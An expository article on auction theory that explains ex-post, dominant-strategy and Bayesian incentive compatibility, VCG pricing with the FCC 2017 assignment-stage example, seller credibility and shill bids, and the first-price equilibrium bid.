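# Ex-post incentive compatibility and bidder risk in auctions

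## The risks a bidder faces and the conditions meant to remove them

An auction is a set of rules that turns bids into a winner and payments. Economists who work in mechanism design start from the result they want and look for rules that produce it. They often look for rules that are ex-post incentive compatible, meaning that each bidder does best by truthfully reporting what they know, whatever the bidders turn out to know, provided the others do so too. "Ex post" means after the fact, because a bidder who learned everything after the auction closed would still not wish they had reported something else.

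### What the bidder does not know

Suppose a farmer is preparing a sealed bid for a used tractor. The farmer thinks it would be worth about 60 to the farm but does not know what the other bidders know. A neighbour may need a tractor badly, and a dealer may have opened the gearbox and found it worn.

The farmer also does not know how the others will bid. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Even if the farmer knew that a dealer had found the gearbox sound, the farmer could not tell whether the dealer would bid nearly the full worth of the tractor or a third less.

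A bidder also faces randomness in what they win and pay, even when their best bid is clear. We can call this outcome risk. A farmer who is quite sure of the best bid may still win or lose with it, may pay 20 or 55, and in some auctions may lose money.

A change in the auction's rules can remove one of these risks and leave the others, or remove one by making another worse. The risks are easy to confuse because the farmer faces all of them at once in an ordinary sealed-bid sale.

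### Types, values and stages

A bidder's type, or signal, is private information that bears on someone's value for the good, whether the bidder's own or another's. The neighbour's need for a tractor bears only on the neighbour's own value, but what the dealer learned from inspecting the gearbox bears on what the tractor is worth to everybody.

Bidders have private values when each bidder's value depends only on their own type, and interdependent values when it also depends on what rivals know. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) covers both cases for two bidders by setting each bidder's value equal to their own type plus β times the rival's type, with β between 0 and 1. Values are private when β is 0. When β is 1, the good is worth the same to both bidders, but neither knows how much. If β is one half, a bidder of type 60 facing a rival of type 20 has a value of 70, but cannot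 calculate it without knowing the rival's type.

Not knowing rivals' types can hurt a bidder because it makes the competition hard to predict and, when values are interdependent, also leaves the bidder unsure what the prize is worth.

At the ex ante stage, a bidder knows no one's type, not even their own. At the interim stage, each bidder knows only their own type, and this is when the farmer fills in the form. At the ex post stage, everyone's type is known. The same auction can look good at one stage and bad at another.

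### Why it is enough to study truthful reports

Auctions can be sealed or open, have one round or many, and charge fees or not. Theorists simplify this variety by studying direct mechanisms, in which each bidder reports a type and the reports determine the winner and the payments. The revelation principle justifies this approach. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no bidder can gain by deviating alone. For any equilibrium of any auction, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original auction.

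Izmalkov (2005), in *Bayesian-Nash games*, explains the short proof with a trusted agent who plays the original auction for every bidder. Each bidder tells the agent a type, and the agent makes the bid that this type would have made in equilibrium. If a bidder could gain by lying to the agent, that bidder could also have gained in the original auction by bidding as another type, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Roger Myerson lists five independent discoveries of the principle between 1977 and 1981, all building on earlier ideas of Gibbard and Aumann.

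For example, two bidders have private values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In the equilibrium Izmalkov gives, each bids half their value. The matching direct mechanism awards the good to the bidder with the higher report and charges them half of that report. If the rival is truthful, a bidder of type 60 who reports x wins with probability x/100 and then gains 60 − x/2. The bidder's average gain is highest with the truthful report of 60, where it is 18, and falls to 17.5 with a report of either 50 or 70.

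The principle does have a limit. It guarantees that truth is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and there may be others.

### Three conditions for truthful reporting

Some notation makes the conditions easy to compare. Fix one bidder. Let s be that bidder's type and x the type the bidder reports; let t be the list of rivals' types and y the list of their reports. The bidder wins with probability q(x, y), pays p(x, y), and values the good at v(s, t). The bidder's gain is

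U(x, y; s, t) = q(x, y) · v(s, t) − p(x, y).

The reports are listed before the semicolon and the true types after it. The winner and the payments depend only on the reports, while the value depends only on the true types.

An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truth is a best report whatever the others report:

U(s, y; s, t) ≥ U(x, y; s, t) for every s, x, t and y.

It is ex-post incentive compatible if truth is a best report at every realisation of types, provided the others report truthfully:

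U(s, t; s, t) ≥ U(x, t; s, t) for every s, x and t.

And it is Bayesian incentive compatible if truth is a best report on average over rivals' types, given the bidder's beliefs and truthful rivals:

E[U(s, t; s, t) | s] ≥ E[U(x, t; s, t) | s] for every s and x.

The E stands for an average over t, weighted by what a bidder of type s believes about the rivals. Many writers call this last condition "interim incentive compatibility", because the bidder takes the average at the interim stage. The two names mean the same thing here, as they do in Bergemann and Morris's *Robust mechanism design*, which uses the phrase "interim (or Bayesian)".

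The ranking is easy to prove. The dominant-strategy inequality holds for every list of reports y, including the truthful list t, so it implies the ex-post inequality. The ex-post inequality holds for each t separately, so it also holds when averaged over t with any weights, which gives the Bayesian inequality.

Neither implication can be reversed in general. The half-your-report auction, for example, meets the Bayesian condition but not the ex-post one, because telling the truth maximizes a bidder's expected payoff but not the payoff against every rival type. Against a rival of type 20, a bidder of type 60 wins by telling the truth, pays 30 and keeps 30. A report of 21 would also have won, at a price of 10.50, and would have left the bidder 49.50.

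Bergemann and Morris (2003), in *Robust Implementation*, illustrate the gap between ex-post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility with an example that involves no money. Two people each have one of two types, and the pair of types determines which of four outcomes is right for both. The rule picks the outcome that fits the two reports. If both tell the truth, each gets 3. If exactly one lies, each gets 0. If both lie, each gets 1. Truth is a best report against a truthful partner at every combination of types, so the rule is ex-post incentive compatible. But against a partner who lies, truth yields 0 and a lie yields 1, so truth is not a dominant strategy, and lying by both is also an equilibrium at every combination of types. A participant need not know the partner's type but does need to trust the partner to be honest, so the only uncertainty that matters is strategic.

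### With private values, two of the conditions become one

That example depends on each person's payoff varying with the other's type. Take the dependence away and the gap closes. With private values t drops out of the value, so the gain is U(x, y; s), and the proof takes two lines:

Ex-post incentive compatibility requires U(s, t; s) ≥ U(x, t; s) for every s, x and t.

Any list of reports y that rivals could send is also a list of types they could have, so we can replace t with y. This gives U(s, y; s) ≥ U(x, y; s) for every s, x and y.

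The second line is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The argument is the first theorem in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. A rival who lies looks exactly like an honest rival of some other type, and with private values the bidder has no reason to care which it is. The difference matters a good deal to the bidder when values are interdependent, because the lie changes the price without changing what the good is worth.

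The result requires reports to be possible types, and it applies only to truthful reporting. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) treats ex-post equilibrium as weaker than dominance in a family of mechanisms that includes the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is consistent with the result, even though values are private there, because an ex-post equilibrium need not be truthful. With values between 0 and 100, suppose one bidder always bids 100 and everyone else always bids 0. The high bidder gets the good for free, and anyone who outbid them would pay 100 for something worth at most 100. No bidder regrets their bid, whatever the values turn out to be, yet bidding 0 is not a dominant strategy. Ex-post equilibrium only requires each strategy to be best against the bids that rivals' strategies can produce, which here excludes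 most possible bids. Truthful rivals can produce every possible list of reports, so truthful reporting has to be best against all of them.

### What the designer has to know

Of the three conditions, only the Bayesian one depends on beliefs. In the half-your-report auction, suppose the bidder of type 60 comes to think that the rival's type lies between 0 and 40. Reporting 40 now wins for certain at a price of 20, for a gain of 40, while reporting truthfully would gain 30. Truth is no longer the best report, even though the auction's rules have not changed.

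A designer who does not know what bidders believe about one another would want truth to be best under every belief, which requires the ex-post condition. If the ex-post inequality fails at some s and t, then a bidder of type s who is certain that the rivals' types are t will lie. So a direct mechanism that keeps bidders truthful under every belief must satisfy the inequality everywhere. Bergemann and Morris prove a more general version in *Robust mechanism design*. They allow mechanisms in which people also report their beliefs, and the two requirements are still equivalent when the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of types, or when payments are unrestricted. The equivalence can fail when payments must sum to zero.

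The inequalities above measure gains in money and take plain averages, which treats bidders as risk-neutral. If the reports determine the winner and payments without a lottery, the ex-post inequality compares two certain sums, and bidders will agree on which is larger whatever their attitude to risk. The Bayesian inequality compares two gambles, which a cautious bidder and a risk-neutral one may rank differently.

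Feng and Wu match each condition to what bidders can be expected to know. A Bayesian mechanism is enough if bidders know how types are distributed and can predict one another's bidding. If they are unsure of the distribution but can still predict one another's bidding, an ex-post mechanism is appropriate. If they can do neither, truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy at every realisation of types. Feng and Wu call this requirement ex-post strategy-proofness, and it becomes very severe when values are interdependent.

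The strongest available condition is not always the best choice. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out that efficient mechanisms with dominant strategies generally fail to balance the budget, so money has to be brought in from outside or taken out. They show that a Bayesian mechanism can avoid this problem if beliefs meet a certain compatibility condition. But the extra freedom of the Bayesian condition sometimes brings no benefit. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) notes that in certain classes of problems, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has an ex-post incentive compatible counterpart with equivalent outcomes.

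### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than its present name. In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet defined a "uniform equilibrium" as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium at every possible combination of types. They called a mechanism "incentive compatible" if truth-telling is such an equilibrium, and "strongly incentive compatible" if truth-telling is dominant. In a companion paper of the same year, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, they called the first property incentive compatibility "under complete ignorance", meaning that participants have no probabilities for one another's types, and traced it primarily to Hurwicz's work of 1972. Both papers assume private values, which makes the two properties equivalent by their own theorem, so there was little reason to study the weaker one separately.

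Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, sorted six concepts of efficiency by the stage at which they judged people's welfare and whether they counted incentive constraints. According to Bergemann and Morris, Holmstrom and Myerson discussed ex-post incentive compatibility under the name "uniform incentive compatibility".

Cremer and McLean (1985) introduced the words "ex post" in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, where they wrote of an "ex post Nash" equilibrium. Because their buyers' valuations depend on other buyers' characteristics, such an equilibrium need not be one in dominant strategies. They gave sufficient conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus, meaning the winner's entire value for the good, in an ex post Nash equilibrium. Bidders can then safely report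 truthfully, but on average they gain nothing.

### Taking part is a separate question

All three truthfulness conditions compare one report with another. None of them compares reporting with staying at home. That comparison is the business of individual rationality, which requires that taking part be no worse than staying out, and it too comes in three strengths. Count staying out as a gain of zero. Ex-post individual rationality requires

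U(s, t; s, t) ≥ 0 for every s and t,

so that no truthful bidder ever ends up worse off. Interim individual rationality requires only that the average gain be at least zero for each own type s. The ex ante version averages over the own type as well, and a bidder could accept it only by signing up before learning anything.

A flat charge of 10, payable by both bidders whatever they report, can make some bidders unwilling to join the half-your-report auction without changing their incentive to report truthfully. The charge appears on both sides of every truthfulness inequality and cancels. Before the charge, a bidder of type s wins with probability s/100 and keeps s/2, an average gain of s²/200. Averaged over all types, this is about 16.7, so after the charge the auction is still worth 6.7 to a bidder who does not yet know their type, and it is ex ante individually rational. A bidder who knows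 their type is 60 expects 18 − 10 = 8 and would also join. A bidder of type 40 expects 8 − 10 = −2 and would not join, nor would anyone below about 44.7, so the interim condition fails. The ex-post condition fails more widely, since every loser pays 10 and gets nothing.

An auction can just as easily satisfy the participation condition but not the truthfulness condition. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. With private values, a bidder who bids truthfully never loses or makes money, and so has an incentive to understate their value.

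Checking participation is fairly simple in an ex-post incentive compatible auction. Suppose the rivals' types are fixed, and a bidder of type s wins with probability q. A bidder with a slightly higher type could report s, win with the same probability and pay the same amount, and would gain more than type s by q times the difference in their values. The lower type could likewise imitate the higher one. *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (2021) uses the two resulting bounds to show that a truthful bidder's gain rises with its own type at q times the rate at which its value rises. If a higher type never means a lower value, the gain never falls as the type goes up, and only the lowest type needs checking. The auction is then ex-post individually rational exactly when the lowest type pays no more than its probability of winning times its value, for every list of rivals' types.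 This is an extra condition on payments that the truthfulness inequalities do not imply.

Ex-post individual rationality is also the only one of these conditions that directly limits outcome risk, and it only rules out losses. A farmer who can never lose may still not know beforehand whether the gain will be 40 or nothing. A bidder with a dominant strategy knows what to report, but the price remains as uncertain as the rivals' bids. An auction should therefore be assessed by which of the three risks it removes: uncertainty about rivals' types, about their strategies, or about what the bidder will win and pay.

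## The second-price auction with private values

William Vickrey proposed the second-price auction in 1961. It works like an ordinary sealed-bid auction, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. With private values, this rule makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy. However, the price is still uncertain, and the seller may collect very little or be tempted to cheat.

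### Why it is best to bid one's value

Suppose the tractor is worth 60 to the farmer, whatever anyone else knows about it. Let b be the highest rival bid. The farmer does not know b, but it must be below, above or equal to 60.

Suppose b is below 60, say 45. A bid of 60 wins, and the farmer pays 45 and gains 15. Any other bid above 45, such as 50 or 500, gives the same result. If the farmer bids below 45, he doesn't get the tractor and gains nothing.

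Suppose b is above 60, say 70. Any bid below 70, including 60, loses, and the farmer gains nothing. A bid above 70 wins, but then the farmer pays 70 for something worth 60.

If b is exactly 60, the farmer gains nothing by winning and nothing by losing, so all bids are equally good.

Bidding 60 is therefore never worse than any other bid, and every other bid is sometimes worse. A farmer who bids 55 misses a gain of 3 when b is 57, and one who bids 65 loses 2 when b is 62. The proof doesn't depend on where b comes from, so 60 is still the best bid if the rivals are truthful, confused or guessing at random. People in laboratory auctions nevertheless often bid more than their value. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, point out that bidders have no reason to spend money finding out about their competitors, which is pure waste from society's point of view.

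The rule works because the farmer's bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. It is as if someone had written a price on a card and, before turning it over, asked the farmer for the highest price they would pay. The half-your-report auction fails because a winner who lowers their report also lowers their price.

### The lowest report that would still win

We can work out every rule with this property for a single good. Fix the rivals' reports y, and compare two types of the same bidder, s and a higher type s′. If truth is best for both, then

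s · q(s, y) − p(s, y) ≥ s · q(s′, y) − p(s′, y)

s′ · q(s′, y) − p(s′, y) ≥ s′ · q(s, y) − p(s, y).

Add the two lines and the payments cancel, leaving

(s′ − s) · (q(s′, y) − q(s, y)) ≥ 0.

So the probability of winning can never fall as the report rises. In an auction without lotteries, this means that the bidder wins with a report above some threshold c(y) and loses with one below it. All winning reports must carry the same price, since otherwise a winner would pick the cheapest one. All losing reports must carry the same charge for the same reason. A bidder whose value is exactly c(y) must be indifferent between winning and losing, so winning must cost c(y) more than losing. If losers pay nothing, the winner pays c(y), the lowest report that would still have won. Conversely, any rule of this form makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, by the farmer's three cases with c(y) in place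 of b.

With lotteries, the bidder in effect pays a separate threshold price for each increase in the probability of winning. If the lowest type is 0 and pays nothing, the payment is

p(s, y) = s · q(s, y) − ∫ q(z, y) dz, with z running from 0 to s.

For example, suppose a bidder wins half the time with a report between 20 and 60 and always with a higher one. The bidder then pays 10 on average with a report between 20 and 60, and 40 (half of 20 plus half of 60) with a higher one.

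The threshold can differ from the highest rival bid. A seller can set a reserve price, a minimum below which the good stays unsold, and the threshold is then the reserve or the highest rival bid, whichever is higher. A seller can also favour some bidders. In *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018), the best auction for a seller who faces dissimilar bidders converts each bid into a score. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose the seller multiplies a small farm's bids by 1.25. The farm's bid of 60 then counts as 75 and beats a dealer's bid of 70, and the farm pays 56, because 56 times 1.25 is 70. Truthful bidding is still best for both bidders, but the auction is inefficient because the tractor goes to the one who values it less.

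### Several goods at once

The extension to several goods carries the names of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, usually shortened to VCG. Each bidder reports a value for every bundle of goods they might receive. The seller chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment of bidder i = W(without i) − (what the others' bundles are worth to them by their own reports).

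Here W(without i) is the highest total value the others could have had if bidder i had stayed away. With one good, the second-highest bidder would have received it if the winner had stayed away, so the formula gives the second-highest bid.

Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy. Bidder i's gain is the true value of their own bundle, plus the reported value of the others' bundles, minus W(without i). The last term does not depend on i's report, and the seller maximises the sum of the first two when i reports truthfully. If i lies, the seller maximises a different total, so i cannot do better.

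Davis, Totschnig and Vetta (2026) give an example with two identical items in *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets*. Red would pay 6 for one item and 5 more for a second, Blue would pay 7 and then 2, and Green wants only one, at 3. The best allocation gives one item each to Red and Blue. Without Red, Red's item would have gone to Green, so Red pays 3. Without Blue, Blue's item would have gone to Red, who values a second one at 5, so Blue pays 5 for an identical item.

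An auctioneer can reach the same prices in an open auction, using a method devised by the economist Lawrence Ausubel. The price rises from zero, and bidders state how many items they want as it rises. When a bidder's rivals together want fewer items than remain, that bidder gets the leftover item at the current price. Green drops out at 3, so Red's only remaining rival is Blue, who wants one of the two items, and Red gets the other at 3. At 5, Red gives up on a second item, and Blue gets it at that price.

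### A clear best bid and a random price

The earlier example has one good and two bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a bidder with a value of 0.8 and the rival both bid truthfully, the bidder wins whenever the rival's value is below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and pays the rival's value.

The bidder never regrets bidding 0.8. If the rival's value is 0.7, the bidder gains 0.1, and no other bid would have lowered the price. If the rival's value is 0.85, the bidder loses the auction, and could have won only by paying more than the good was worth to the bidder. The bidder never loses money, so the auction is ex-post individually rational.

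Yet a bidder with a value of 0.8 does not know what they will pay if they win, whereas in a first-price auction they would. The winner's price is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8/√12, or about 0.23. The bidder also has a 20% chance of losing and gaining nothing, so their average gain is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The best bid is the same whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. A bidder who dislikes risk might consider raising the bid to 0.9 to make winning more likely, but this would only add wins at a loss. Lowering it to 0.7 to keep the price down would only give up gains.

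Risk aversion does lower what the auction is worth to the bidder. Suppose the bidder's satisfaction is the square root of the gain, a common way to model risk aversion. Average satisfaction is then (2/3) × 0.8^1.5, or about 0.477, the same as from a certain gain of 0.228. The bidder would therefore pay at most 0.228 to enter, although the average gain is 0.32. If the seller charged a fee of 0.25, the bidder would stay away, but if they did enter, they would still bid 0.8.

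### Millions in bids and no revenue

The United States Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used VCG payments in part of an auction that ended in March 2017. The FCC bought broadcasting rights back from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile carriers in two stages. Carriers first bought a number of interchangeable blocks in each region. They then bid for the particular frequencies they wanted, from A to G, in an assignment stage that used VCG payments. Any carrier with several blocks in a region was sure to get adjacent ones.

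*Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017) lists the bids for an area that covers De Kalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. Dish Network had already bought one block there, and T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular had bought three each.

| Bidder | Bids in the assignment stage (US$ million) | Received | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish Network | 0 for A; 0 for D; 0.237 for G | A | 0 |
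| T-Mobile | 0.4 for ABC; 3.5 for BCD; 0.01 for DEF; 0 for EFG | BCD | 0 |
| U.S. Cellular | 0 for ABC; 0 for BCD; 4.0 for DEF; 8.7 for EFG | EFG | 0 |

The chosen assignment has a total value of 12.2 million, and the next best, with Dish on D, only 9.1 million. Dish wanted G and did not get it, but the two larger carriers, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular, pay nothing for keeping it out. To calculate U.S. Cellular's payment, we set its bids to zero but still let it have three adjacent blocks. T-Mobile's bid for BCD still wins, and Dish still cannot have G, because U.S. Cellular would be left with A, E and F. Dish gets A in either case, so U.S. Cellular's bids do not reduce the value the others receive, and it pays nothing. If we set T-Mobile's bids to zero instead, U.S. Cellular's bid for EFG is enough to keep Dish off G, so T-Mobile pays nothing either. Both payments are zero because the VCG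 formula removes one bidder at a time, and Dish would have got G only if both carriers had withdrawn their bids.

Maniyar (2026) points out in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that the government and Dish could both have gained from a side deal. U.S. Cellular got block G for free, although Dish had offered about $237,000 for it. Selling G to Dish for $100,000, say, would have left both Dish and the government better off. An outcome is in the core if the seller can't make a separate deal with any group of bidders that would benefit everyone in the deal, so this outcome was outside the core.

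The assignment stage accounted for only about 0.7% of what the carriers paid. According to Ausubel and colleagues, 38 of the 228 assignment auctions ended outside the core and three raised no revenue, which they believe was the first time this had been seen in practice. Core prices would have raised $140.3 million instead of $135.9 million if the bids had stayed the same. They warn that the bids would probably have changed, since core prices give bidders a reason to shade.

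Ausubel and colleagues, who worked on the auction's design and software, suggest that the FCC may even have wanted low prices at this stage. Only money from the first stage counted towards the auction's revenue target, and carriers who expected to pay little for their assignment could afford to bid more for their blocks beforehand.

Ausubel and Baranov returned to the case in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Maniyar reports their calculation that the government could have removed the reason for the side deal by collecting only about $237,000 of the $12.2 million the two carriers had bid. So the core problem explains very little of the missing revenue. The government earned almost nothing mainly because the carriers wanted different frequencies and hardly competed.

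Maniyar gives an even simpler example of this. A seller has three identical licences, and two buyers each want one, which they value at 10 and 8. Neither buyer takes a licence away from the other, so the VCG prices are zero. The outcome is in the core because no group could do better by trading among themselves, but the seller still gets nothing.

### Why truthful rules could not have charged more

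The FCC could not have charged more for those frequencies while keeping truthful bidding, assigning them efficiently, and ensuring that no truthful bidder lost money.

Fix the other bidders' reports. As in the case of one good, a bidder's payment can depend on their own report only through the bundle they receive, because otherwise they would choose the cheapest report that gets them the same bundle. Now let the bidder's report change gradually until the seller switches from one allocation to another. An efficient seller switches when both allocations have the same total value, so at that moment the bidder's bundle improves by exactly as much as the others' bundles get worse. The bidder must be indifferent at this point, or types close to it would lie. The extra payment must therefore equal the others' loss. It follows that

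payment of bidder i = h − (what the others' bundles are worth to them by their own reports),

where h may depend on the others' reports but not on i's. Bengt Holmström proved this in 1979 for a wide range of settings. It requires that the possible values form a connected set, so that one can get from any report to any other by gradual changes.

Voluntary participation then limits h. If bidder i places no value on anything, an efficient seller gives the others the best allocation they could have had without i, so i pays h − W(without i). This bidder will not agree to pay a positive amount, so h can be at most W(without i). Because h does not depend on i's report, the same limit applies to every other type of bidder i. VCG payments reach this limit, so they are the most that any truthful, efficient and voluntary auction can charge, which was zero in De Kalb and Kenosha.

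A seller could charge less, for instance by paying people to attend. If we also require that no bidder ever receives money, h must equal W(without i), so only the VCG payments are possible. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of this in which losers neither pay nor receive anything. They also show that if types are independent, outcomes are efficient and losers pay nothing, each type of bidder expects to pay the same under Bayesian incentive compatibility as under VCG, so a seller gains nothing on average by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility.

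To earn more, then, the seller has to give something up, and with a reserve price the seller gives up efficiency. With the two bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1, a seller with no use for the good earns 1/3 on average without a reserve and 5/12 with a reserve of 0.5, but is left with the good a quarter of the time. The reserve also makes the price more predictable, so the bidder faces less outcome risk. A winner with a value of 0.8 now pays exactly 0.5 in five cases out of eight, and otherwise between 0.5 and 0.8. Their average price rises from 0.4 to about 0.56, while its standard deviation falls from 0.23 to about 0.09.

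Many governments have instead given up the guarantee that truthful bidding is optimal. In a core-selecting auction, the seller chooses the allocation that is efficient according to the bids, then sets prices that put the outcome in the core. *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) shows that the core-selecting auctions with the lowest revenue give bidders the most reason to bid truthfully, and that they charge VCG prices whenever those prices are in the core. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and at least six other countries that have sold spectrum through core-selecting auctions.

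The De Kalb figures show how a bidder can exploit such a rule. Suppose the rule had split the $237,000 equally between T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular. T-Mobile could have claimed that BCD was worth only $50,000 to it and the other positions nothing. It would still have won BCD, and since a core rule never charges a bidder more than it bid, U.S. Cellular would have had to pay the other $187,000. But T-Mobile would have needed a good idea of the other bids to try this safely, so a core rule brings back the guessing that VCG payments remove.

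### Bidders who act together or under false names

A dominant strategy is best for a bidder acting alone, but bidders can still gain by acting together. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a sale of two spectrum licences. One bidder wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it, while two smaller bidders would pay $0.5 billion each for one licence. If everyone bids truthfully, the first bidder wins. But if the two smaller bidders each bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because the other's bid alone is enough to defeat the first bidder. A single bidder who wanted both licences could do the same by registering under two names.

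Extra competition can also reduce revenue. If both small bidders really valued a licence at $2 billion, the seller would earn nothing, but without one of them the seller would earn $2 billion. All these examples depend on a bidder who values the licences only as a pair. If that bidder instead valued each licence separately at $1 billion, the two small bidders with values of $2 billion would pay $1 billion each.

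Ausubel and Milgrom's claim that none of these problems arises when every bidder regards the goods as substitutes is too strong for revenue. Hartline (2026), in *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets*, shows that VCG revenue can fall when a buyer's value rises, even in a matching market, where each buyer takes at most one good. For example, Ann wants only good A, which she values at 10, while Bob values A at 8 and B at 0. Ann wins A and pays 8. If Bob's value for B then rises to 9, he wins B, Ann has no competition for A, and both pay nothing.

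A bidder who expects to lose can also bid higher out of spite to make the winner pay more, which costs the bidder nothing as long as they still lose. As a precaution against this, the FCC offered bidders frequency options that could not win, so that they could not work out from the list what their rivals held and aim bids at those rivals.

### A seller who invents the second bid

So far we have assumed that the seller follows the rules, but in a sealed second-price auction the winner often cannot check. Suppose the farmer bids 100, wins, and receives a bill for 99. A rival may have bid 99, or the seller may have made up the figure after reading the farmer's bid. Akbarpour and Li cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second bid was much lower.

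Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the seller does best by following the rules, even when they could break them without any single bidder noticing. The sealed second-price auction is not credible when bidders send their bids privately. It would be credible if everyone announced their bids publicly at the same moment, but few real auctions work like that. Vickrey had noticed the problem and described the first-price auction as "automatically self-policing", since the winner knows what they bid and therefore what they owe.

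A truthful bidder is still safe from losses, since even a dishonest seller cannot charge more than the bid without being caught. But bidding truthfully is no longer a dominant strategy. If the seller always inflates the second bid to just below the winning one, the farmer's own bid sets the price, and the farmer should bid less than 60. How much less depends on what the rivals are likely to do, so the farmer again faces strategic uncertainty.

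An ascending auction solves this problem. The price rises until only one bidder is left, who wins at that price. With private values, a bidder's best plan is to stay in until the price reaches their value, and the winner pays roughly the second-highest value, as in the sealed version. But the seller never finds out how high the winner would have gone, so a seller who invents another bid may drive the winner away and be left with the good.

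Whether fake bids raise the seller's expected revenue depends on the reserve price. Suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a single bidder remains at a price of 0.2. If the seller uses fake bids to push the price to 0.5, the bidder stays with probability 0.5/0.8, and the seller earns 0.31 on average instead of 0.2. So an auction without a reserve is not credible. Now suppose a single bidder remains at 0.6. If the seller pushes the price to 0.7, the bidder stays with probability 0.3/0.4, and the seller's average revenue falls to 0.525. Fake bids lower expected revenue at any price from 0.5 up, so a seller who sets the reserve at 0.5, which is also the reserve that maximises revenue, has no reason to cheat.

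Akbarpour and Li show that this holds in general for bidders with independent private values from the same distribution, under a standard regularity condition. Among revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays, the ascending auction with the right reserve is the only one that is both credible and truthful in dominant strategies. The first-price auction is the only credible one in which everyone bids only once. No auction of this kind is credible, truthful in dominant strategies and limited to one bid per bidder. A dominant strategy requires the winner's price to depend on the rivals' bids, and a seller who has already seen all the bids can misstate the rivals' bids to the winner.

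Online advertising may have run into this problem. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in a trade newsletter that some ad sellers raised their minimum prices after the bids came in. That year several large exchanges began to switch from second-price to first-price auctions, and by 2019 the whole display advertising industry had switched, according to *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025). Distrust may have been one reason for the change, though the timing alone does not prove it.

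### Shill bids

A seller can also cheat by bidding under a false name, which is called shill bidding. Unlike a bid invented afterwards, a shill bid submitted without seeing the others is just one more rival bid, so the farmer's three cases cover it and 60 is still the best bid. A shill bid of 0.5 has the same effect on revenue and on the winner's average price as a secret reserve price of 0.5. But if the seller knows what the bidders are willing to pay, they can use a shill bid to take nearly all of the winner's gain. An ascending auction does not help, because the seller knows exactly when to stop bidding.

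*Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of the bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were shills, and that 22% of the listings contained shill bids. A New York City rule, repealed in 2022, allowed auctioneers to announce fictitious bids only below the seller's secret reserve price. The major auction houses have said they intend to keep following it.

Zeng looks for auctions in which shill bidding never profits the seller, even one who knows every buyer's value. The number of buyers is random, since otherwise an extra bidder would reveal the shill bidding. The auction must also protect buyers from losses and give them no reason to use false names. The only revenue-maximising auction that meets these conditions is essentially a first-price auction that conceals the number of bidders. In that auction, a shill cannot change what the winner pays, and the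 seller cannot use shills to make the competition look stronger than it is. But buyers in a first-price auction have no dominant strategy.

With a posted price, the seller names a price and sells to someone willing to pay it, so the price does not depend on anyone's bid, real or fake. Zeng finds that this earns the most among auctions that reveal the number of bidders and still resist shill bids under slightly stricter conditions. Zeng also reports that Shinozaki arrived at posted prices too, in 2025, while requiring truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy. A buyer then knows the price before deciding, but the seller can no longer earn more when several buyers value the good highly.

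## The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the seller cannot overcharge them, and every bidder knows what they would pay if they won. The hard part is choosing the bid. Bidders who bid their full value gain nothing even if they win, so they shade their bids, bidding less than the good is worth to them. How much they should shade depends on the other bidders.

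### The equilibrium bid

Suppose n risk-neutral bidders have independent private values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. We look for an equilibrium in which every bidder with value v bids β(v), where β is an increasing function.

A bidder with value v could also bid as if their value were x. They would then win if all n − 1 rivals had values below x, which happens with probability x^(n−1), and their average gain would be

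x^(n−1) · (v − β(x)).

Raising x a little wins some extra auctions, each worth v − β(x), but also raises the price in all the auctions the bidder would have won anyway. In equilibrium the bidder must want to choose x = v, so the two effects must balance there:

(n−1) · v^(n−2) · (v − β(v)) = v^(n−1) · β′(v).

If we move everything containing β to the right, that side becomes the derivative of v^(n−1) · β(v), and the left side becomes (n−1) · v^(n−1). Integrating from 0 gives v^(n−1) · β(v) = (n−1) · vⁿ/n, and therefore

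β(v) = (n−1)v/n.

With two bidders, each bids half their value; with three, each bids two thirds; and with ten, each bids nine tenths. If all n − 1 rivals have values below v, the highest of those values is (n−1)v/n on average, which is also the bid of a bidder with value v. Each bidder therefore bids what they expect the strongest rival's value to be, assuming that their own value is the highest.

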